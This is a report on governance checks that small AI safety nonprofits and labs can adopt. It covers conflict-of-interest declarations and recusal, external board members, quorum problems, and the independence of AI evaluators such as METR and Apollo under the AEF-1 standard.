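# Governance checks that small AI safety nonprofits and labs can realistically adopt

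## What these groups are like and what a governance check can do

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Some of the work happens inside frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable models. Small independent groups, most with fewer than fifty staff, do much of the rest. They do research, test models, brief politicians or organise protests. A governance check is a standing arrangement that lets someone other than the people running a group see, question or stop what they do. Small groups can realistically adopt five: conflict-of-interest rules, external board members, independent audits, outside review of strategy, and an ombudsperson, meaning an independent and impartial person who hears concerns from staff and others in confidence, outside the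 chain of command.

The field grew out of a few overlapping circles. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* begins the field's history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the development of AI more capable than people. In 2005 the institute turned to the dangers of such AI. Effective altruism, a movement that Oxford academics named in 2011, is an effort to do the most good with a given amount of money or working time. During the 2010s it became the leading influence on philanthropy about AI risk, and many of the field's staff, board members and donors know one another through it. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, makes grants mainly from the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Campos and Schiff describe it as the field's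 main funder, with $330 million in grants by 2023.

### Five kinds of group

Research nonprofits depend on donations and publish their findings. One of them, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent $6.5 million in 2024 but took in only $1.5 million, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of its tax filings. It could afford the gap because it held $16.5 million in assets. Others have smaller reserves. Forethought, which studies the transition to superintelligent AI, asked donors for $3.9 million in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) and expected its existing money to last until mid-December 2026.

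Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, usually with access the developers grant. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that measures what the most advanced AI systems can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The 2024 filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* records revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million, and METR's website lists more than thirty staff.

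Advocacy groups can have a wide reach with very few people. ControlAI (2026), which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, reported that a team of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. PauseAI UK is even smaller, and *One year of PauseAI UK* puts its total cost at about £100,000 a year. Its sister organisation, PauseAI Global, had paid all of this up to that point.

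Some projects have no legal entity of their own and operate under a fiscal sponsor, which is a registered charity. According to Convergence's *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, the sponsor receives and holds the money, provides contracts, files the returns and ensures that the spending serves a charitable purpose. Many sponsored projects have only one or two people, but a sizeable organisation can also use the arrangement. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems covertly pursue goals of their own, started in 2023 and had a fiscal sponsor until January 2026. Its *About* page has since listed about 37 staff.

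Apollo then joined the last group, the small for-profit labs. Apollo Research (2026) explained that it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a nonprofit could serve. It therefore became a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose alongside profit, and raised money from investors. Luthien (2026), a lab with two founders, made the same change because a startup programme it had joined required a for-profit structure and because grants arrived too slowly.

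This report uses three invented groups from across this range to work out costs. Group A has 6 staff and spends $1 million a year, group B has 15 staff and spends $4 million, and group C has 35 staff and spends $15 million. ControlAI is about B's size by headcount, and METR and Apollo are nearer to C. A check that costs $20,000 a year takes 2% of A's spending, 0.5% of B's and just over 0.1% of C's. C would hardly notice the expense, but A could use the same money to pay part of somebody's salary. It is also harder to keep a complainant's identity secret in a small group, because if a member of A's staff complains about the director, the director has only five people to suspect.

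### Who holds the power

A board is the group of people with final legal authority over an organisation. According to EA Good Governance Project's *The Role of a Non-Profit Board*, a guide for charities in the effective altruism movement, the board holds all power until it delegates it, and remains responsible for whatever it delegates. The board appoints the chief executive and holds that person to account, makes decisions that would bind later executives, and examines whether the organisation should exist. The guide acknowledges that founders find it easiest to fill a board with friends, but recommends that they strengthen it quickly. It also advises board members to stay out of bookkeeping, fundraising and managing junior staff, because doing this work makes it harder for them to judge it.

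State law gives directors of US charities a duty of care (to inform themselves and decide as a sensible person would) and a duty of loyalty (to put the charity's interests before their own). Many states add a duty of obedience to the charity's stated purpose. Most small charities have no voting members, so the directors choose their own successors, and donors and staff cannot vote them out. The main outside authority is the state attorney general, who can take directors to court. *The OpenAI Governance Transition* recounts how the attorneys general of California and Delaware won several concessions, including the survival of a governing nonprofit foundation, before OpenAI could complete its restructuring in October 2025. A charity that spends $1 million a year can expect far less attention from its attorney general.

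UK charities call their board members trustees, and the duties are much the same. But a UK charity normally cannot pay its trustees without specific authority, so the chief executive seldom has a vote on the board, whereas in the United States a founder often runs the charity and sits on its board. England and Wales have a dedicated regulator, the Charity Commission, which can open inquiries and suspend or remove trustees. It opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of effective altruism.

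Directors of a company with investors owe care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. In a public benefit corporation, they must weigh the shareholders' financial interests against the stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Under the law of Delaware, where Luthien registered, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over that balance, so control depends on who holds the votes. Luthien's founders hold shares that carry seven votes each. If every other share carries one vote, the founders can outvote everyone else as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. Luthien's charter also provides for a director elected by a separate "mission guardian" body, but the founders have postponed filling the seat without setting a date. Apollo has gone further by reserving one of its three board seats for a "mission director" independent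 of the company and its funders, and it gave that seat to Daniel Kokotajlo. The mission director may put the mission ahead of other considerations, but the other two directors can still outvote him on any question decided by a simple majority.

| Legal form | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who can remove a board member | Which outsider can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US charity | The board | The other directors, or the voting members if the charity has any | The state attorney general, through a court; the federal tax authority, over tax status and excessive payments to insiders |
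| Charity in England or Wales | The trustees | The charity's legal members, who in many small charities are the trustees themselves | The Charity Commission |
| Company with investors | The board | Shareholders with a majority of the votes | A court, if a shareholder sues |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | Nobody: the project has no board with legal power, and the sponsor's board answers under its own legal form | The sponsor's regulator |

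In both kinds of charity, a small board can end up accountable only to itself. If the trustees are the only members, or the directors elect one another, nobody else in the organisation can remove a board that has stopped paying attention, and the regulator will probably learn of the problem late.

### Why conviction raises the risk

Many of these are high-conviction groups, meaning that their members believe their work helps prevent a catastrophe. They may well be right, but the belief changes how they see rules. Suppose a director thinks a campaign has a one-in-a-million chance of averting human extinction. One millionth of eight billion lives is 8,000 lives, so a fortnight's delay for a conflict-of-interest review looks like a harm to other people. The same reasoning would just as readily excuse misleading a donor or breaking the law. In most workplaces a colleague would object, but here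 the colleague may have reasoned the same way. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". They also note that an extinction can happen only once, so a group gets little feedback on whether its strategy is failing.

Nobody has good figures on how often this reasoning ends in misconduct. The starkest recent case involves Stop AI, a San Francisco protest group. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that one of its co-founders disappeared after allegedly assaulting another leader in an internal dispute, during which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned the police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. Colleagues did object in this case. Stop AI removed him, and Holly Elmore, who runs the separate group Pause AI US, says she had earlier thrown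 out both of Stop AI's founders because they favoured breaking the law in protest. But one case from a protest group at the edge of a field that mostly does desk work is weak evidence about research nonprofits, and people without a cause also steal from their employers and cover for their friends. The argument supports only a narrower conclusion, that a high-conviction group should expect its own members to waive rules for the sake of the mission and should not count on friends to speak up.

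### Preventing, detecting and correcting

Governance checks, like accounting controls, can be sorted by whether they prevent, detect or correct a problem. Suppose group A's director wants to pay $60,000, or 6% of the year's spending, to a consultancy that her husband owns. She has a conflict of interest, which is a tie of money, work, family or friendship that could sway a person's judgement on a decision, or that a reasonable outsider would expect to. A recusal rule, which would require her to leave both the discussion and the vote, can prevent harm by letting the rest of the board decide whether the contract is worth the money. The rule works only if the others know about the marriage. If she keeps quiet, the group needs a way to detect the conflict, such as an auditor who samples contracts or an ombudsperson the bookkeeper can safely talk to. Someone then has to correct the problem by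 cancelling the contract, recovering the money or dismissing the director.

Only the last of these steps needs formal power, which most checks lack. An auditor writes a report, and an ombudsperson listens, advises and passes concerns on. In a strategy review, outsiders assess a group's goals, assumptions and chosen means. They can conclude that a well-run programme is a mistake, which no audit of the accounts would catch, but they too only produce a document. In a small charity, nearly all of these checks rely on a board that is willing to act on what it learns. An external board member therefore matters to the other checks, because without one their findings may go to the people they concern. An external member is someone whose job, grants, close personal ties and career prospects do not depend on the group, its main funders or the companies it judges.

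### Independence and capture

A check is useful only if the person carrying it out can give an unwelcome answer without serious consequences for themselves. Auditors distinguish two senses of independence. Independence in fact means that the examiner's judgement is free of outside pressure. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe so. An examiner can have either without the other. Because nobody can inspect a state of mind, written rules mostly govern appearance, by addressing who pays, who appoints, and who is related to whom. MIT's *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Research Policy* treats both conflicts and the appearance of conflicts as matters to disclose and manage, and adds that neither implies wrongdoing, which is useful to tell staff who see disclosure forms as accusations.

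At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves." Outside evaluators address this complaint, but two of them, METR and Apollo Research, handle their financial ties to the companies differently. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that frontier company employees make or direct, but it accepts access to models and large amounts of free usage from the companies it assesses. Apollo Research generally asks the companies to pay a market price, on the view that a mature industry pays its evaluators. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants or investments from the companies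 beyond the contracts themselves, and requires recusal for any individual with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. METR's arrangement looks cleaner to an outsider, at least as far as cash goes. Neither policy settles whether the evaluators' judgements are independent, and both organisations need the companies' permission to do much of their work.

A check is captured when it serves the people it should be checking, or whoever pays for it. For example, a house buyer often hires the inspector recommended by the estate agent, who earns a commission only if the sale goes through. An inspector who reports a rotten beam and stops the sale gets fewer recommendations than one who calls the beam "serviceable", so most of the work eventually goes to inspectors who seldom stop a sale. This can happen without bribes or lies, even if every inspector sincerely believes in his own standards.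 The buyer is then worse off than with no inspector, because she relies on the report and stops looking for faults herself. A small group creates the same incentive when its director picks and pays the reviewer and decides whether to invite them back.

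## Writing conflict-of-interest rules for a close-knit field

The other four checks all rely on somebody knowing who has ties to whom. A board cannot pick an independent auditor, or ask one of its members to leave the room, if nobody has written down that the treasurer lives with a grantmaker. Such ties are more common in AI safety than in most lines of work, because people fund, hire, marry and share houses with people whose work they may later have to judge. A rule that banned every tie would leave a small group with nobody to make decisions. The rules therefore have to require people to record their ties first, and then treat a shareholding or a marriage more strictly than an old acquaintance.

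### The procedure

A two-page policy, a form and a spreadsheet are enough to run it. The steps go in this order:

1. List the kinds of tie that count. The board adopts the list, so that nobody has to decide alone whether a friendship is close enough to mention.
2. Collect declarations. Board members, senior staff and anyone who judges a grant, a job candidate or an AI company fill in the form when they join, then every year, and again within two weeks of any change. A yearly form alone could miss a February job offer until the following January. The chair also opens each meeting by asking about ties to the items on the agenda, because people forget what they declared.
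3. Give each tie to an unconflicted person to judge. An external board member is the natural choice. The person with the tie supplies the facts and then has no say. If the judge has a tie to the same matter, someone else takes over. A group with no external member can ask its fiscal sponsor, or the director of a group with different funders.
4. Choose a response. Disclosure leaves the person in place and tells those who will rely on the decision about the tie. Recusal takes the person out of the room for that item. Removal ends the tie itself, for instance by selling the shares or resigning from the other board. A promise to give the shares away some day removes nothing, because the owner can still change her mind.
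5. Record the result. The minutes give the tie, the judge's decision and reasons, and the times at which a recused person left and came back.

Suppose a researcher at group B is comparing the safety policies of four AI companies when her partner takes a job at Anthropic. She reports it that week. The external board member gives the Anthropic chapter to a colleague and lets her continue with the other three, provided the published comparison discloses her partner's job. Transformer, an online publication about AI, applies nearly the same rule to its reporters. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, but allows the reporter to write about its competitors or the wider industry if the article discloses the conflict.

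A harsh verdict on three rivals would still help her partner's employer. Medicine has a stricter rule, as the computational social scientist Bak-Coleman notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines, a panel member's tie to a company counts as a conflict if the company makes a competitor of a product under discussion. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations that the tie affects. This is weaker than recusal and suits cases where the group needs the member's knowledge.

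The routine paperwork takes little time. If each form takes 30 minutes to fill in and 15 minutes to review, group B, with 15 staff and a board of five, spends 15 hours a year on it. Recusal is a larger burden because the group must do without the recused person's work. Group C can usually find another researcher for the Anthropic chapter. Group A has perhaps only two people who could write it, so it may have to pay an outsider or publish without the chapter.

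### Which ties to declare

The table gives one set of defaults. The cut-offs are judgement calls, and a group that grades AI companies needs tighter ones than a group that runs a reading course.

| Tie | What to declare | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Salary, consulting fees and personal grants, now and in the past four years | Recusal from decisions about the payer while the payments last and for a year afterwards; then disclosure |
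| Equity | Shares, options and AI-related funds, including a partner's | Sale, or recusal from any decision that could affect their value |
| Prospective jobs | Applications, talks and offers, from the first serious conversation | Recusal until the talks end, and for some months afterwards |
| Partners and close family | The relative's employer, board seats and shares | Recusal from decisions about that employer |
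| Housemates and former partners | The person's employer, and any grant or job the group may decide on | Recusal if the decision affects the person directly; otherwise disclosure |
| Close friends | Friends whose job, grant or reputation depends on a decision | The same as for housemates |
| Other roles | Every board seat, advisory post and grantmaking role, paid or unpaid | The judge compares the roles with one another as well as with the decision |

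Past jobs belong on the list because a person who left a company last month still has friends there and may own shares. Journals limit how far back disclosures must go. PNAS, a general science journal, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant, according to Bak-Coleman. The standard form for medical journals, published by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, covers the past 36 months. Both periods apply to disclosure, which takes an author only a sentence. Four years of recusal would be a far heavier burden in a field that recruits so heavily from the companies it studies, so the table has people declare jobs from the past four years but recuse themselves only over those from the past year.

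Friendship is the hardest tie to define. Transformer discloses only romantic and financial relationships, not friendships. That rule is easy to follow, and without it a reporter who knows many people in the field would have to attach a list of friends to every article. But a board member deciding whether to renew a friend's salary is in a different position from a reporter quoting a friend. A practical test is whether the decision could lead to news that the decision-maker would hate to deliver in person. This test covers a friend whose grant is up for renewal, but not acquaintances from conferences.

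People will also hesitate to tell an employer whom they are dating or who turned them down for a job. The group can limit the intrusion by showing the details only to the judge and telling everyone else just that a colleague has a conflict on item four. These measures won't stop someone who decides to lie, but a written register makes lying riskier because a colleague who knows about the relationship can see that it wasn't declared.

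### What the Effective Ventures inquiry found

Effective Ventures Foundation UK had a rule about conflicts of interest but no procedure for finding them. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder gave heavily to effective altruist causes, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. At the time, the charity held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, which that foundation had created. The Charity Commission, the regulator, opened an inquiry in December 2022 and reported the results in *Charity Inquiry* (2024).

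The dual roles made it unclear whether the two trustees were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at a given time. This finding is a reason to ask about unpaid posts, since one of the two roles carried no salary. It does not show that either trustee favoured FTX, but the confusion is itself a problem because staff who receive an instruction from such a trustee cannot tell which organisation it comes from.

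The charity's governing document already explained how to manage conflicts, but trustees and employees had received no formal training or guidance on what counted as a conflict, how to raise it or how to resolve it. Many small groups are probably in the same position, with a conflicts clause that a lawyer copied into the articles at registration and nobody has read since. The inquiry does not show that training would have changed any decision.

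Until October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed, the charity did not require new trustees to disclose potential conflicts when they joined. The Charity Commission concluded that the lack of a formal process had exposed the charity to risk, although in practice no issues arose.

The investigators also found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the money from the FTX Foundation, and none that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. Defenders of the charity can fairly cite this, since the investigators had used their legal powers several times to obtain information from the trustees and from third parties. But this is weaker than finding that the trustees had managed every conflict properly, because a charity that does not ask for declarations has fewer records that could reveal a mishandled conflict.

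Once the conflict was obvious, the trustees dealt with it well. They excluded the two trustees with FTX ties from all discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy, calling them "non-participating" trustees. The others took legal advice and returned about $4.2 million, and the regulator praised their speed. Both of the excluded trustees resigned during the inquiry. An informal board therefore managed recusal in a highly publicized crisis, but this is little evidence of how it would have handled a less visible tie. A declaration form also would not have revealed the fraud at FTX, because it only records who has a tie to a donor. Assessing the donor's honesty requires other checks.

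The Charity Commission warns charities that conflicts are more likely when a board is small, when trustees are closely related, or when the charity deals with organisations in which its trustees have interests. Most AI safety groups meet at least one of these conditions, and many probably meet two.

### METR's question and the AEF-1 checklist

Somebody has to judge each tie disclosed on the form, and the field's evaluators have produced two models for doing so. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes an additional test from METR's full policy. METR's staff write down every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment, along with what those people contributed, and then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all of it would have "materially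 less trust in the assessment".

The second model is AEF-1, a standard for independent third-party evaluations of AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for overseeing AI, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. METR's staff also contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). AEF-1 comes with a checklist. Among the clauses that Bak-Coleman quotes, one prohibits the company under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Another concerns whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" that company or a direct competitor. A third requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.

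The checklist covers facts, so two honest people filling it in for the same project should give the same answers, and a reader can compare evaluators. METR's question can cover any tie, including ones nobody thought to list, but the answer depends on how the person answering imagines an outsider. People in a high-conviction group are likely to imagine someone rather like themselves.

In his second post, published on 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist has many gaps. Its employment question covers only the present, so an evaluator who left the company last month, finished a consulting contract last week or has a job offer in hand can truthfully answer "No". He says that every conflict policy he has read asks about the recent past. In one of his examples, a researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its safety report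 on the model GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. In another example, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI, but that report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job.

The most telling case is a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from the disclosures that METR published with the assessment, so METR's practice of disclosing whatever it has not mitigated revealed a tie that the checklist had missed. That counts in favour of METR's model, at least for finding ties, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator stayed on the project. A job negotiation is about the easiest conflict to deal with by recusal, because it is temporary and usually involves one person.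 Readers who learn of the talks can trust the assessment a little less, but they cannot tell how much the talks affected it.

Bak-Coleman uses an invented story to make his case about family and friends. A man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, who still works there, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman says that no specific prompt in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this. An honest evaluator would surely report it anyway under the general clause on potential conflicts, so AEF-1 does not permit the arrangement. But the story shows that the standard relies on the evaluator's conscience for the disclosure of siblings, job offers and family money, and people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it.

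Other recent statements on evaluators also focus on money and ownership. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts. Its specific minimums concern ownership or governance by AI companies, other significant business with them, and payment that depends on the findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially. None of these specific requirements covers personal relationships, such as an evaluator's marriage to the company's head of safety.

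After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1 as their independence guidelines, and he responded with a second post. The Forum does not seem to have replied to that post publicly, though it has had only two days. The Forum's obvious defence is that AEF-1 calls itself a set of minimum conditions, and that evaluators can add stricter rules, as METR does.

A small group can combine the two models with little effort. It can extend AEF-1's factual questions to cover the past four years, job talks, and partners, siblings and housemates, then end the form with METR's question to catch whatever the list missed. A real outsider should answer that last question, as Bak-Coleman's first post shows. He applies METR's test to the evaluators as a whole, asking readers how they would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators were called "Cleaner Futures".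 METR's test is based on what a reasonable person unaffiliated with METR would think, and he is such a person, though plenty of people in the field would find his comparison unfair.

### Marriages, friendships and shared offices

In September 2026, the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. It gave two examples from METR. The first was METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The second was that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

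A METR spokesperson answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. If so, the marriage did not tie the investigator to a sitting OpenAI board member during the investigation. The spokesperson did not address the period in which OpenAI and Christiano may have been discussing the seat. Board appointments usually take time, and a rule on prospective roles would require people to declare a possible role, their own or a spouse's, from the first serious conversation. Nothing in Curi's report indicates that such talks overlapped with the investigation. A dated register entry recording when the investigator learned of the offer would settle the question.

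In a report quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted, and that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic. The comparison is useful, but Gyges may go too far in applying it to the whole organisation. Auditors' rules on personal relationships apply mainly to the people on the job and those who can influence it, so an accounting firm can often keep a client by changing the team. METR could do the same if enough of its staff have no close ties to the company in question, though Gyges evidently doubts that it has enough.

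Recusal does not work for a shared building, because everyone in it has the same tie and nobody is left to take over. Individual declarations do not help either. The group can move out, or it can disclose the arrangement in every report it affects, as METR did.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models, Curi reports. Both points are true. Somebody who has trained a large model knows where the weaknesses are, and excluding everyone with a friend at OpenAI would exclude much of the field's talent. Some ties will therefore remain across the field, but this doesn't explain why a particular person has to lead a particular investigation. METR can often assign someone else, though group A often cannot. A group that says a tie was unavoidable should be able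 to name the other people it considered. If there were none, a reasonable fallback is the cardiologists' arrangement, in which the person with the tie explains what they know and someone else writes the conclusion.

### One expert in several roles

A field short of experts also gives the same people many jobs, and each appointment may be sensible on its own. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) examines the case of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. In April 2025 the government gave notice of a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, so that it could employ the report's writers. In July 2025 he joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a British programme that funds research. The programme supports 60 projects,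 and Bengio leads one of them at LawZero, another nonprofit he founded, with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. He also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI and advises bodies in the European Union and Canada.

None of this was secret, and Kahl says that his questions are for the institutions and are not allegations against Bengio. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the grant, the government answered that the advisory board has no role in selecting individual grants. That is a real safeguard, but in its published answer the government did not say what interests the board members had declared or whether anyone had recused themselves, which the question had also asked. Advisers can also influence a programme before anyone applies, by helping to decide what kind of research it should fund. The Alignment Project published its first call for proposals the same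 day it announced the board, and Kahl could not establish whether the board had helped to write the call.

He traces the difficulty to how institutions check for conflicts. A procurement review covers one contract, and a grant panel considers one application. Each can do its work properly while nobody examines how a person's roles affect each other. The number of pairs of roles that might conflict grows quickly, from three for a person with three roles to fifteen for a person with six.

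Overlapping roles also cause problems for small groups. Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, had also been a founding adviser at Transluce, which chairs the Forum whose standard, AEF-1, METR applies to itself. That career is not improper, but a reader who sees that METR meets AEF-1 should know about the connection. Suppose a board member of group B also advises a fund and sits on the board of another grantee. If she helps the fund choose its priorities in spring, recuses herself when B applies in summer, and votes in autumn on a joint project between B and the other grantee, each body can truthfully record that it followed its rules. Addressing this takes little work. Each person lists every role on one declaration form, and the judge looks for pairs that bear on the group's own decisions. B does not have to police the fund, but it should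 not assume that the fund has dealt with the overlap. Anyone who may later apply for money, or has close ties to an applicant, should also not help write the criteria.

Kahl cites the UN panel as an example of good practice. Its 40 members came from more than 2,600 applicants, and the UN assessed their declarations before nomination and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. However, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), published two months before Kahl wrote, covers what is apparently the same panel. The British newspaper's investigation found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged conflicts. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders can still object to the ties that remain after a body has collected declarations and agreed on recusals, especially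 if they learn of those ties from a newspaper.

### When too few members can vote

Strict recusal can leave a small board unable to act. Group B's board has five members and a quorum of three, so at least three must take part for a decision to be valid. A fund offers B $600,000, or 15% of its yearly spending, if it starts a new programme. One board member works for the fund, another is married to one of its grantmakers, and a third is in talks about a job there. All three recuse themselves and leave the room, and the two who remain are too few to make a valid decision.

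Two members remain. B's articles, like those of many English charities, say that a member with a conflict does not count towards the quorum on that item, so the board is one short of its quorum of three. It cannot lawfully accept the grant, even if both remaining members strongly favour it, and it cannot lawfully vote to refuse it either. If the three conflicted members came back and voted, they would break the conflict rule and the quorum would still be one short. Some US states let conflicted directors count towards the quorum while leaving the approval to the others, so a group there should check its state's law along with its own bylaws.

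B has several ways out:

- The person who judges conflicts can look again at the weakest tie. If the talks about a job turn out to be a single unanswered email from a recruiter, disclosure may be enough, and that member can return. The board will badly want this answer, so someone outside it should give it.
- The board can appoint new members without ties to the fund. The conflict concerns the grant, so all five can normally vote on appointments, though the fund's employee should not propose the candidates. One new member is enough if the articles fix the quorum at three. If they define it as more than half of the board, B needs two, because three of six is only half and four of seven is a majority.
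- If the charity has legal members other than its trustees, they may be able to authorise the decision. In England and Wales the trustees can also ask the Charity Commission to authorise it.
- B can amend its articles to lower the quorum to two. This may be lawful if B follows the proper procedure, but it lets two people commit the whole group, and a change made for the sake of one grant looks bad.
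- B can let the offer lapse, or ask the fund to wait until one of the other remedies has taken effect.

Boards can plan for recusals more easily before a conflict arises. B has five board members and a quorum of three, so it can still make a decision with two recused. If each member had an independent one-in-five chance of a conflict on any given decision, three or more would have one on about 6% of decisions. But conflicts in this field are not independent. Members who met through the same funder will all have to recuse themselves when the board considers that funder's grant, which for many groups is the largest decision of the year. A board whose five members have ties to five different organisations will rarely lose more than one at a time, even though it has just as many ties to declare.

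## Finding external board members and giving them real power

Even a board that has a quorum is a weak check if its members would lose a job, a grant or a friend by voting against the director. External members would not, but they are hard to find, and they can't provide much oversight if the group keeps them from talking to staff, seeing the accounts or speaking with anyone without the director present.

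Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who has sat on many boards, wrote in *Nonprofit boards are weird* (2022) that board members ordinarily have great power but give the work little attention, don't know exactly what they are responsible for, and answer only to one another. He thinks things go better when one person "owns" a task and has both the power and the time to do it.

People agree less about the solutions than about the problem. In 2023 Julia Wise, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Ozzie Gooen, both of whom had served on boards in the effective altruism movement, gathered advice from board members and staff inside and outside it. They found no consensus on which reforms effective altruist groups should put first, and they left open whose idea of "best practice" a group should trust. A group setting up a board therefore has to rely mostly on other people's experiences,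 including bad ones.

### Who counts as external

A candidate can take the test in writing in ten minutes:

1. Does the group pay you or your employer, or has it done so in the past year?
2. Does your salary, or any grant you hold, come from the group's main funder, directly or through another organisation?
3. Do you work for, own shares in or hope to join a company that the group judges?
4. Is the director, another board member or the funder's grantmaker your partner, relative, housemate or close friend?
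5. Would voting to dismiss the director hurt your chances of a job or grant you may want?

Anyone who answers yes to any of the five questions is not external, though they may still make a good board member. The second question is the strictest, because a researcher at any nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports would fail it at every other group that has Coefficient Giving as its main funder. That rules out a large part of the field. People early in an AI safety career can rarely answer no to the fifth. A retired auditor who donates to the cause could pass all five, because the questions are about what a person could lose, not how much they care about the mission.

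Employees of the main funder never count as external board members. Wise and Gooen note that funders outside the movement, such as the Ford Foundation, often put an employee on a grantee's board, and that this can let the funder see legally privileged information it could not otherwise receive. But staff and other board members may speak less frankly in front of a funder's employee, so the other members may want a separate private channel.

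Stephen Robcraft, who runs the Good Governance Project, a free service for effective altruist organisations, sets a looser standard. In *The Good Governance Project is offering free support to identify and select board members* (Robcraft, 2024), he says the board as a whole should be separate from the staff and other key stakeholders, but individual members need not be. A board of five could then have three external members, plus the founder and a researcher from the field. The three external members could dismiss the director without the votes of the other two, so the group can choose those two for their knowledge.

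External members can also become less independent over time, for example by becoming friends with the director over six years of monthly dinners. The group can repeat the five questions each year along with the conflict forms, and limit members to two three-year terms. Wise and Gooen also favour fixed terms, partly because this makes it easier to part with a member who has lost interest.

### From a skills list to a first meeting

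The group should write down which skills its board lacks before anyone suggests candidates. Zachary Robinson became chief executive of Effective Ventures' American charity in January 2023, two months after FTX collapsed. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024), he says that board selection there used to focus on fields like philosophy and on familiarity with effective altruism, and later gave more weight to operational experience. A small board needs someone who can read internal accounts and notice if money is missing. It also needs someone who has managed senior people and, ideally, had to dismiss one. Knowledge of AI is less urgent, because the staff usually have plenty of it.

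Next, the group advertises the seat. Robcraft points out that it is unclear who should run the search, because the executives have a conflict of interest and the existing board has no time. A board member other than the founder could lead it and leave much of the work to Robcraft's project, which offers to design the process, screen applications and support the interviews. The founder can meet the finalists and put objections in writing, but someone else should draw up the shortlist. When One for the World, a charity that asks people to pledge part of their income, held an open search in 2023, more than 20 applicants met its standard. Some were so impressive that the charity would have expected them to refuse and so would not have approached them. A group with a narrower or more controversial mission may do worse.

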